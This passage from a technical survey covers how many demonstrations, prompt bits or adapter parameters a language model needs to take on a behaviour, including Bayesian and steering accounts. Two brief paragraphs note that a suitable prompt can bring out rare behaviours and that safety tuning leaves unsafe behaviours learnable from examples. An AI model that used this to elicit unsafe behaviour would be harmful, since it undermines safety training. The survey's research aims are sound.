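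The effect of worked solutions depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 problems with step-by-step solutions. Models without a reasoning mode, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, gave unstable results and often got worse with more examples. Reasoning models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 kept improving on mathematics. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 66.2 percent with 16 examples to 73.1 percent with 128, while it wrote 24 percent fewer thinking tokens. With its reasoning mode switched off, it scored 65.8 percent on the same 128 examples. The demonstrations apparently replaced some of the thinking, much as a hint does in Pass's measure.

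Chung and colleagues also found that the differences in score between random orders of the demonstrations shrank as the prompt grew in classification tasks, but increased in reasoning tasks with worked solutions. In those reasoning tasks, the score from a single random order therefore becomes a less reliable estimate of the expected score as the prompt gets longer and takes more compute to test.

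Other experiments confirm that the decline can be severe. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance rose and then fell in every model tested, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding high-quality examples eventually lowered accuracy below its level with no demonstrations. Most of these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may use long prompts better than the models they tested.

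If the score peaks and then falls as demonstrations are added, a threshold above the peak has no demonstration count. For a threshold below the peak, N(τ) gives only the number of demonstrations at which the score first passes it. If a model first passes at 50 demonstrations and fails again at 500, N(τ) is still 50, so it is useful to report the whole range of n over which the behavior appears.

### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

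Demonstrations can help a model recognize a task it already knows or learn a new mapping. A film review followed by "positive" mostly identifies the task, since pretraining has already taught the model to judge tone. If the labels are meaningless words, the model has to work out from the examples which word goes with which tone.

Researchers separate the two effects by changing the labels. Examples with random labels still show the type of input, the available labels and the format, but not which label is right, so any improvement in the model's ordinary answers must come from recognition. With flipped labels, every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", and the model has to follow the reversed rule. A model that normally scores 90 percent would score 10 percent here if it recognized the task but answered as usual. Its score has to rise well above 50 percent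 to show that it has learned the reversal, because it could reach 50 percent by guessing.

The reversal is difficult for small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), whose full title says that small language models "cannot flip their labels", included tests with swapped labels for positive and negative text. But in one task from *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), the examples swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate", and every model improved with them, including models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights. The findings may be compatible, because a model whose accuracy on swapped labels rises from 10 to 30 percent has improved but still usually gives the ordinary label.

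In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how models learn arbitrary labels. Attention heads, the units of a self-attention layer, compare the class of the new question with those of the examples and copy the matching label. Other components suppress the ordinary meaning of the label words. In one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, this suppression was stronger in the models that did better on flipped labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes task recognition and task learning to separate sets of attention heads, and tests whether the sets are independent by disabling each one while the labels are flipped.

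Some reversals are hard to teach a model through examples in the prompt but easier to teach by fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, examples in the prompt worked very poorly, while fine-tuning worked much better. Honda and colleagues saw a milder case with GPT-4.1. Their written summaries did worst on a task that required the answer "ambiguous" when a sentence didn't settle whom a pronoun referred to, and the model kept using common sense to pick someone. When the researchers removed the advice to use world knowledge and told the model not to use it, accuracy rose from 87.0 to 89.7 percent.

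If a model already knows a task, the number of demonstrations it needs with ordinary labels mainly measures how easily it recognizes the task. With meaningless labels, the count measures how many examples the model needs to learn the mapping. With flipped labels, it also includes the examples needed to overcome the model's habit of giving the usual labels. Suppose a model needs 2, 20 and 200 examples in these three conditions. The first count means that two examples are enough to identify the task, but it would be a misleading measure of how much those examples taught the model.

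Demonstration count and prompt length can give very different measures of the flipped task's complexity. An instruction to swap the two labels adds only a few words to a text prompt, but a model that follows it immediately might need 200 flipped examples to learn the swap from demonstrations alone.

### Well-chosen examples

Random examples usually repeat information, so a score averaged over random draws can make a concept look harder to convey than it is. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows the concept picks the examples instead. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples from which a given learner can identify it.

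*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a task with a teaching dimension of two, in which the learner has to find the boundary between negative and positive examples on a line. A teacher can place one example just to each side of the boundary, so two examples are enough for any precision. With n random examples, the gap between the nearest examples on either side of the boundary is about 2/n of the line, so narrowing it to 1 percent takes about 200 examples.

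Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, apply the idea to examples in a prompt. One of the tasks their theory covers has inputs of three binary digits. A hidden rule selects some of the three positions and gives the answer 1 if they contain an odd number of ones. The examples 100, 010 and 001 each test one position, so three chosen examples reveal the whole rule. For n random examples, the probability of identifying it is

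(1 − 2^(−n)) (1 − 2^(1−n)) (1 − 2^(2−n))

which is 33 percent for three examples and reaches 95 percent only at eight. A single question may need less information than the full rule. The answers for 100 and 010 already determine the answer for 110, even though the third position remains unknown. For tasks in general, Alpay and Alakkad prove that it is NP-complete to find the smallest set of examples that forces an answer. Picking the best demonstrations can therefore be as hard as searching for the shortest text prompt.

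Teaching dimension ignores the length of the examples, so a single enormous example counts as less than two tiny ones. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The Teaching Size*, therefore count bits. If S is a set of examples and Φ(S) is the concept the learner infers from it, then

teaching size of c = min { bits needed to encode S : Φ(S) = c }

The experiments used a programming language of seven instructions and a learner that chooses the shortest program consistent with the examples, subject to a time limit. One program in this language could be taught with a single example of nine symbols, or with two examples totaling four symbols. Another program, which moves the first digit of a string to the end, can't be taught with a single example, because any one example also fits a shorter program that drops the first digit and always adds the same digit at the end. The pair 0100 → 1000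 and 10010 → 00101 rules out the shorter program, because the digits added at the end differ.

With an efficient encoding, the example sets were almost always shorter in bits than the programs they taught. This is possible because the learner is already biased toward short programs, so the examples only have to rule out the shorter alternatives, and in effect they form a compressed program.

A set of examples that is minimal for another learner may not be enough for a language model. In *Think Big, Teach Small*, Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 the minimal example sets for 300 of these programs. It applied the concept correctly to new inputs in 18 percent of cases. Two more examples raised this to 31 percent, and another three raised it to 43 percent. GPT-3 did much better on simple concepts. With all the examples, it scored 75 percent on programs of one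 or two instructions and 22 percent on programs of seven or eight.

A learner can also fail because it misjudges whether an example fits a concept. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, tested GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting on multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. They gave it a number divisible by only one of these and asked which one. A perfect learner needs only that example. The model chose wrongly less than 10 percent of the time for numbers on which it rarely made mistakes when asked about each divisor separately. For other numbers it was often wrong more than half the time. A good teacher therefore picks examples that the learner can check easily, and a learner that makes more errors needs more examples.

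### Whether simpler concepts are easier to learn in context

If a model learns logically simple concepts from fewer examples, demonstration counts should partly agree with description length. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested a related prediction using a made-up word, "bnik". Each example gives a total number of objects and the number one person has, then states whether that person has "bnik" of them. The hidden meaning might be "fewer than 5", which takes one logical or arithmetical operator, or "more than 5 and fewer than 10", which takes three.

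The researchers sampled 18 concepts at each complexity from one to five operators. Every prompt contained ten positive and ten negative examples, followed by a new case. As complexity rose from one operator to five, average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 percent for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and from 90 to 74 percent for Qwen2 with 72 billion. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96 for the four models tested. Each correlation uses only five averages, which leave out the variation between individual concepts, and the one for the largest model was not quite statistically significant.

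The experiment fixed the number of examples at 20 and measured accuracy instead of the number of demonstrations needed. With the smaller Gemma model, 20 examples were enough to reach 80 percent accuracy on the average one-operator concept but not on the average five-operator concept. It is unknown how many more examples the complex concepts need, or whether any number would be enough.

The concepts may also have been familiar to the models even though the word was new. "Fewer than 5" is a common idea in English, while a random combination of five operators probably has no familiar name. The models may have recognized the simple concepts but had to learn the complex ones, in which case familiarity would explain part of the difference. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar concepts with the same number of operators would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of complexity.

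*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes a more direct test of preference. GPT-4 received examples that fitted both a simple and a complex logical function, and its answers to new inputs followed the simple one. When the examples fitted only the complex function, its answers followed that one instead. This suggests that complex concepts could need more demonstrations partly because the examples have to rule out every simpler concept that the model would otherwise prefer.

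The number of operators in a concept depends on the logical language. "Exactly one of A and B" takes one operator if the language has a symbol for it, but four if it must be written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) discusses simulations by Carcassi and Szymanik in which neural networks learned logically simpler categories more easily, but the strength of this effect depended on which operators the language included. In later simulations, Carcassi and Szymanik tried to infer a learner's operators from its behavior and succeeded in well under 1 percent of cases. For concepts of one to five operators, changing the language can change which ones count as simple, so a correlation with operator counts in one language is only limited evidence that the models have a general bias toward simplicity.

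## Prompts as evidence in Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

A model's preference for familiar or simple behaviors can be described as a prior, the probability of each behavior before the prompt. Demonstrations then act as evidence, and the number needed depends on how improbable the behavior was initially and how strongly each demonstration favors it over the alternatives. If this account is right, that number reflects the prior along with other quantities, such as the strength of the evidence.

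### Inferring a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces in-context learning to the structure of pretraining text. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the first sentences what kind of document the text is, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the most probability on "Polish" because, on their account, the two examples have identified the concept.

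An ideal predictor averages over all the concepts θ that might apply:

P(output | prompt) = sum over θ of P(output | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt)

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior times the probability of the prompt under that concept. A model need not calculate this explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the process amortized inference, because the compute-intensive step, learning the inference rule, happens during pretraining, and the model only applies the rule afterwards.

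One difficulty is that prompts don't resemble pretraining documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most likely answer still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that for every rival concept

KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_k > e_start + e_join

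Here k is the number of tokens in an example. KL_j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at token j, which measures how much better, on average, the true concept predicts that token than the rival concept does. The terms on the right are fixed allowances for the unnatural start of each example and for the join between examples. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, and both input and label tokens contribute.

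The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurred in training. It also assumes that the documents came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple generators that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each one. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens from five such generators. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data came from only one generator, or when the prompts came from generators absent from training. Examples can raise the probability of a behavior only if the prior includes it, which is also why prompting failed for Genewein and colleagues' two-coin mixture.

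Two of the networks, with 12 and 16 layers, predicted held-out training text equally well, but the 16-layer one was more accurate in context, at 85 percent compared with 81 percent. Two models that fit the same text equally well can therefore need different numbers of demonstrations.

### How many examples it takes

The simplest case has two candidates, a target behavior with prior ρ+ and the model's usual behavior with prior ρ−. Suppose the target gives each demonstration probability P+ and the usual behavior gives it P−. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the target by P+/P−. If the demonstrations are independent once the behavior is known, the odds after n of them are

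odds = (ρ+ / ρ−) × (P+ / P−)^(s n)

The exponent s is the update strength per example. It equals 1 for an ideal predictor and is lower for a model that responds too weakly. Setting the odds to 1 and solving for n gives the number of examples needed for even odds:

n = ln(ρ− / ρ+) / ( s ln(P+ / P−) )

For example, let P+ be 0.8, P− be 0.2 and s be 1, so that each demonstration multiplies the odds by 4. A target with a prior of 0.001 starts at odds of 999 to 1 against. Five demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,024, which is just enough to make the target more likely than not. A target with a prior of one in a million needs ten, because 4^10 is 1,048,576. The second target is a thousand times less probable but needs only twice as many demonstrations, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the prior. In bits, the two targets need about 10 and 20 bits of evidence, and each demonstration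 supplies 2.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a result of similar form in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. It applies when a model's output distribution is a mixture of two components and the rarer one, with share α, is distinguishable from the other by at least β per sentence on average. In that case, some prompt brings out the rarer component, and the prompt's length grows with log(1/α) and shrinks as β rises.

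The number of demonstrations needed depends on both how improbable the behavior is and how strong the evidence from each demonstration is. If P− were 0.4 instead of 0.2, each demonstration would double the odds, and the target with a prior of 0.001 would need ten demonstrations, as many as the one-in-a-million target needs when P− is 0.2. Demonstration counts therefore rank behaviors by prior only if each demonstration is equally strong evidence for its own behavior.

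Labels that reverse a familiar rule should be very strong evidence for the reversed rule. If the usual rule gives a flipped label a probability of 0.02 and the reversed rule gives it 0.9, each example multiplies the odds by 45. If s is 1, a model that needed 200 such examples to adopt the reversed rule would have given it a prior of about one in 10^330. A far more plausible explanation is that the model updates much more weakly than Bayes' rule requires, or that it isn't choosing between two stored rules at all.

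Odds of 1 to 1 may also be too low to reach the threshold. In the first example, a model at these odds gives the next correct label a probability of only about 0.5, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. Reaching a threshold of 0.75 requires odds of 11 to 1, which takes seven demonstrations instead of five, and no number of demonstrations is enough to reach a threshold above 0.8.

An instruction is evidence too, and one sentence can do the work of many demonstrations if that sentence rarely appears in training text without the behavior. The prior still limits how short the instruction can be. For an ideal predictor, the posterior of the target is

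P(target | prompt) = ρ+ × P(prompt | target) / P(prompt)

Since P(prompt | target) can't exceed 1, the target's posterior can reach one half only if P(prompt) is at most twice the target's prior, ρ+. The prompt's code length is then at least −log2 ρ+ − 1 bits. A behavior with a prior of one in a million needs a prompt of at least 19 bits, or six to seven tokens of ordinary prose at about 3 bits each. Most prompts will have to be longer, because many of their words are about equally likely under every behavior and so provide little evidence. The limit applies to bits, not tokens, and a few gibberish tokens have a long code. This may help to explain why Bhargava and colleagues found no clear relation between a token's initial rank and the number of prompt tokens needed to produce it.

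### Fitting the formula to learning curves

Arora and colleagues turned the two-behavior case into a formula for the whole learning curve. The probability of the next correct example after n demonstrations is

( ρ+ P+^(sn+1) + ρ− P−^(sn+1) ) / ( ρ+ P+^(sn) + ρ− P−^(sn) )

This is the average of P+ and P−, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two behaviors. The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, so the formula describes average progress rather than the effect of any particular example. With a prior of 0.001 and the other values as before, the result is 20 percent with no demonstrations, 24 percent with three, 50 percent with five, 77 percent with seven and 80 percent with ten. The curve starts nearly flat, then climbs quickly and levels off. A power law can't produce the flat start, because it always changes fastest at the beginning.

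*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) considers an alternative in which the model acts on the most probable hypothesis instead of averaging. In this example, the probability would stay at 20 percent for the first four demonstrations and jump to 80 percent at the fifth. Steadily accumulating evidence can thus cause a sudden change in behavior.

In principle, a full curve of the behavior's probability against the number of examples can separate the prior from the strength of the evidence. The midpoint of the rise gives the number of examples needed for even odds, and the steepness gives s ln(P+/P−), the evidence per example. Their product is the logarithm of the prior odds against the behavior. If two behaviors both reach even odds after ten examples, the one with the steeper rise had the lower prior.

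This formula extrapolated better than the alternatives in the tests described earlier, with an error of 4.9 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for a power law and 8.1 percent for a logistic curve. For those tests, Arora and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on a new version of Xie and colleagues' synthetic data. When they fitted the whole learning curve instead, all three formulas did about equally well.

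This advantage depends on the assumption that each behavior gives the same probability to the examples of all the others. A full Bayesian formula for five behaviors needs a separate probability for every behavior's examples under every other behavior, and Arora and colleagues made the assumption to reduce the number of free values. Without it, the extrapolation error rose to 18.2 percent, the highest of all the formulas. The good result is therefore evidence for one restricted version of the theory.

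The fitted values made sense in other ways. The estimated priors were roughly equal, as they should be for training data drawn equally from five generators, and the update strength rose with example length. The researchers could make these checks because they knew the true prior, which nobody knows for a model trained on the web.

The formula also offers a way to tell whether fine-tuning lowers the prior of a behavior or damages the model's knowledge of how to perform it. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on text from one generator, modest amounts of training sharply shifted the prior toward that generator but changed the models' knowledge of the individual generators much less. Larger models needed more training before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed the models' knowledge more and even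 lowered the probabilities of correct outputs for the preferred generator. All the formulas fitted the curves less well after this training.

In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the fit suggested that tuning had made unsafe behaviors less probable before the model saw any examples, but had not removed its ability to learn them from examples. If so, post-training can increase the number of demonstrations needed to elicit a behavior without changing the strength of each one as evidence.

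The fit alone doesn't establish that the models are Bayesian. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 16.3 percent, compared with 16.8 for the power law and 16.0 for the logistic curve. Arora and colleagues accept that formulas with no Bayesian basis fit about as well. A prior estimated from such a curve is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the model learns in context by Bayes' rule.

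### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

More direct tests check properties that any Bayesian predictor must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for one called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and gives heads a probability of 30 percent. It then generates more tosses, reads them and predicts again. The prediction may change in any single run, but the average over many runs should still be 30 percent, because tosses that the model generated contain no new information about the coin.

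Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. After observing 50 tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations became more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. As the data grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than that of a Bayesian predictor. The researchers concluded that these models' in-context learning is not Bayesian.

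Part of the failure over long sequences may arise because the model has more chances to lose track of the task, as Falck and colleagues mention. If a model has a 1 percent chance of losing track at each toss, it has a 22 percent chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63 percent chance within 100. That error would matter little for a demonstration count, because the user supplies the demonstrations. The failures on shorter sequences are harder to dismiss, although the tests used simple synthetic data and models from 2024 or earlier.

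Order effects are more directly relevant to demonstration counts. If examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in any order, but order often affects real models. Even the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained to illustrate their theory varied in accuracy by 10 to 40 percent between orderings of the same four examples.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how many bits the deviations add to a model's code length for the next observation, compared with a Bayesian predictor's. They prove that the average excess for a single ordering equals the excess that would remain if the model's predictions were averaged over all orderings, plus the bits added by using one ordering instead of that average. A model can therefore be sensitive to order and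 still predict almost as well as a Bayesian predictor.

After 256 coin tosses, the excess was 0.020 bits per toss for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. Chlon and colleagues calculated these figures after mixing 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed share of heads, especially after few tosses, when the Bayesian prediction and the observed share differ most. The excess was larger for harder tasks. When the 7-billion-weight model continued a list of number pairs that followed a noisy linear rule, the excess was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100. With a second input variable, it was 0.67 and 0.32 bits.

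These results are evidence that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference when the family of tasks is simple and known. They are weaker evidence about a prior over behaviors such as translating or adopting a persona, where no exact Bayesian answer is available to compare against. Small errors can also add up. An excess of 0.02 bits per example would reach 10 bits after 500 examples, which is about the starting disadvantage of a behavior with a prior of 0.001.

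Models also differ in how strongly they update. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often start with a biased prior about a coin but then update broadly as Bayes' rule requires, so most of the remaining error comes from the prior. The tosses had more influence than an instruction that stated the coin's bias. In *BayesBench* (2026), by contrast, which shows models one toss per turn of a conversation, smaller models often kept their predictions too close to 50 percent, while larger ones frequently pushed them too far toward 0 or 100. In the odds formula, these errors would correspond roughly to values of s below and above 1. Differences in demonstration counts between models may therefore reflect how strongly the models update rather than their priors.

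### Gradient descent and other accounts

Another line of research describes in-context learning as gradient descent. On this view, the way a transformer's layers process the examples resembles making successive small corrections to an internal predictor, although the model's weights stay fixed. Other researchers have found that the algorithm a model uses to learn in context varies with the task, the model's size and the stage of training.

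The gradient descent and Bayesian descriptions can both be true, because the first concerns the procedure and the second its result. If a linear rule's coefficients come from a normal distribution centered on zero and the noise is normally distributed, the ideal Bayesian prediction is the one given by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimated coefficients toward zero. Gradient descent on the ridge regression objective approaches that same prediction step by step. Good predictions on such tasks therefore can't show which description is more accurate.

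*Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from the same hidden-Markov assumption as Xie and colleagues but describes in-context learning as kernel regression, in which the answer to a question is an average of the examples' labels, weighted toward examples that resemble the question. This would fit Zou and colleagues' finding that removing the most similar examples harmed classification the most.

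The number of demonstrations a model needs means different things under different accounts of in-context learning. The two-behavior formula applies only when the model selects between two stored behaviors, and the number then depends on their prior odds. If the model has to estimate a rule with six unknown coefficients, it needs about six examples even without noise, because fewer leave some coefficients undetermined. If it copies labels from similar cases, the number depends on how many kinds of case the examples must cover.

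### Examples and steering

Activation steering can also change the posterior, without adding text. It adds a vector to a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. A common way to obtain the vector is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one set's average activations from the other's.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), steering changes the prior while demonstrations add evidence, so both move the same quantity:

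log odds of the behavior = b + a m + γ n^(1−α)

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, and is negative for an improbable behavior. The steering strength is m, and a is the effect of one unit of it. The last term is the evidence from n demonstrations, where γ sets its size and α sets how quickly the value of further demonstrations declines. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number needed for even odds:

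n = ( −(b + a m) / γ )^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0 and there is no steering, this reduces to the earlier formula. If α is above 0, the number of demonstrations needed is no longer proportional to the log of the prior odds. With α at 0.5, for example, it grows with the square of the log odds, so a behavior that needs 20 demonstrations is only twice as improbable, measured in bits, as one that needs 5, assuming the same γ. Multiplying the midpoint of a learning curve by its steepness would misestimate the prior unless the calculation allowed for α.

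Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about five personas that the model rarely adopts by default, with up to 128 demonstrations and a range of steering strengths. They fitted the four constants to some strengths and predicted the results for others. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds correlated at 0.97 with the observed number. Steering toward a persona reduced the number needed, and steering away from it increased the number. The approach also worked for sentiment labels with permuted meanings.

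With no demonstrations, the steering strength needed for even odds is −b/a, which gives another estimate of how improbable a behavior is. This estimate has the same weakness as a demonstration count, because the value of a differs between behaviors, as the strength of an example does. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses, and it covers only choices between a behavior and its absence. Very strong steering did not have the predicted effect, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

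Evidence from inside the network partly supports this account. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of biased dice. Each die from the training data had its own direction in the model's activations. Partway through a sequence, the activations were close to a weighted mixture of these directions, and the weights approximated the posterior probabilities of the dice. In an instruction-tuned language model, similar weights tracked the evidence for Bigelow and colleagues' personas.

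For dice that were absent from training, the model instead estimated the odds from the rolls themselves, provided its training data had been varied enough. It did this using directions nearly at right angles to those for the known dice. This resembles the earlier distinction between recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one. The clear geometry disappeared for sequences with a string of matching brackets scattered among random tokens, where no short summary of the context was enough to predict the next token. So even in small models, some behaviors have no simple internal quantity that could serve as a posterior.

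### Where the prior comes from

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes' rule to pretraining as well as to the prompt. In one experiment, each task is an urn with its own mix of colored balls, and the model predicts the next draw. The paper describes two Bayesian predictors with different priors: a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the urns in the training data, and a generalizing predictor, whose prior covers any mix of colors. The memorizing predictor gives an unfamiliar urn a prior probability of zero, so no number of draws can identify it, whereas the generalizing predictor gradually learns its mix.

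The trained networks behaved like a weighted average of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues model the log odds of the memorizing predictor after T training steps as

γ T^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training data, and K_G and K_M are their Kolmogorov complexities. The exponent β adjusts the complexity penalty for transformers. The first term favors the predictor that fits the training data better, and does so more strongly as training continues. The second comes from a simplicity prior, under which a predictor's probability falls as its shortest program gets longer. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data with several standard compressors and taking the smallest size.

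The memorizing predictor has to store every training urn, so its complexity rises with their number. With few urns, networks generalized early in training and later switched to memorizing, a switch that came much later when there were many urns. The formula used only three fitted constants for each type of task and predicted the balance between the two predictors with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Removing either the simplicity prior or the declining value of further training data made the predictions worse. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) similarly concludes from theoretical analysis that training to predict the next token favors solutions with both low loss and low complexity.

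This is evidence that simplicity influences which prior a network acquires, at least in small networks with two main strategies to choose from, but not that a large language model gives each behavior a prior that falls with the length of its shortest program. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the simplicity prior to whole methods of prediction, and under the memorizing method an urn's prior depends on how often it appeared in training, regardless of how simple its mix of colors is. They also call the assumed link between compressed size and a transformer's real costs a crucial limitation. The fitted penalty for complexity was smaller in networks with wider layers, so a preference for simplicity measured in a small model may be weaker in a large one.

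## Comparing prompts, training examples and weight changes in bits

Developers can also produce a behavior by changing a model's weights. The size of the smallest weight change that produces the behavior is another measure of its complexity, as is the number of training examples needed. Prompts, examples and weight changes are measured in different units, so comparing them requires converting each measurement to bits.

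### Counting changes to the weights

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, normally adjusts every weight, although most tasks need far less freedom. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much is needed by allowing the weights to move in only a few random directions. If θ_0 is the list of pretrained weights, the fine-tuned weights are

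θ = θ_0 + M v

where v is a short list of d trainable numbers and M is a fixed random matrix. Each number in v moves all the weights at once along one direction. The intrinsic dimension, d_90, is the smallest d that reaches 90 percent of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gives an accuracy of 85 percent, the threshold is 76.5 percent.

RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million weights, needed only 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a larger set of paired questions, it needed 774. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this count as the task's description length given the model. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take 6,624 bits, less than a kilobyte. The random directions add almost nothing to this total, since a short random seed can regenerate them. Tarasov and colleagues' shared directions for soft prompts do add to the description length, because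 they contain information from training.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model and measured the intrinsic dimensions of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimensions kept falling, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. Easy tasks had lower dimensions than hard ones throughout, and among existing models, larger ones usually had lower dimensions. These figures are upper bounds, because some directions probably work better than the random ones used. The threshold is also lenient, since if guessing gives 50 percent and full fine-tuning gives 90, a model needs to reach only 81 percent, which is 78 percent of the improvement over guessing.

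Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a more common way to limit the change. For a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, it adds the product of two thin matrices that together contain r × (d_in + d_out) trainable numbers, where r is the rank. These numbers form an adapter. For the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, even a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million numbers, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each. Rank is therefore a coarse measure of complexity, because it is the same for every behavior that takes fewer bits than that.

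The smallest adapter tried so far can also be far larger than necessary. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rank-32 adapters that learned from only 100 problems and matched the mathematical accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers and training favors those that earn a reward. The paper calls the change low-dimensional, but the adapters contained 0.27 to 0.49 percent as many numbers as the models. In a model with 7 billion weights, 0.27 percent would be about 19 million numbers.

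### Very small adapters

Training a few numbers can be enough for some tasks. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which reuses the main directions already present in each weight matrix. It combines these directions using fixed random matrices and trains only the number that scales each random matrix. All layers can share these numbers, so an adapter can have as few as one trainable number.

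Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 76 to 91 percent. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95 percent. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take 208 bits, about as many as 12 raw text tokens. When they instead trained the model to imitate reference solutions, accuracy was 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. They attribute the difference to the many details of wording in a reference solution that the model has to learn even though they don't affect correctness. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per sampled answer, but that bit concerns only correctness.

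The 208 bits probably did not teach the model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making its solutions longer. The model's high starting score in another of the paper's training setups supports this. There, it scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 numbers raised that to 91.8. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from adjusting to one setup. The gain was more substantial on harder problems. Over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

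The result also depends on the model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many numbers as Llama models for the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer numbers to come within 5 percent of full fine-tuning. All the experiments involved mathematics, so they don't show whether other behaviors fit into so few bits.

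An adapter this small lets researchers search for weight changes without gradients. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried candidate values and scored each by the share of problems the language model solved. They used a statistical model of the scores to choose the next candidate. For adapters of up to four numbers, this matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning with about 30 percent of the computation. Searching over text prompts is harder because tokens can't change gradually.

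### How many bits a parameter holds

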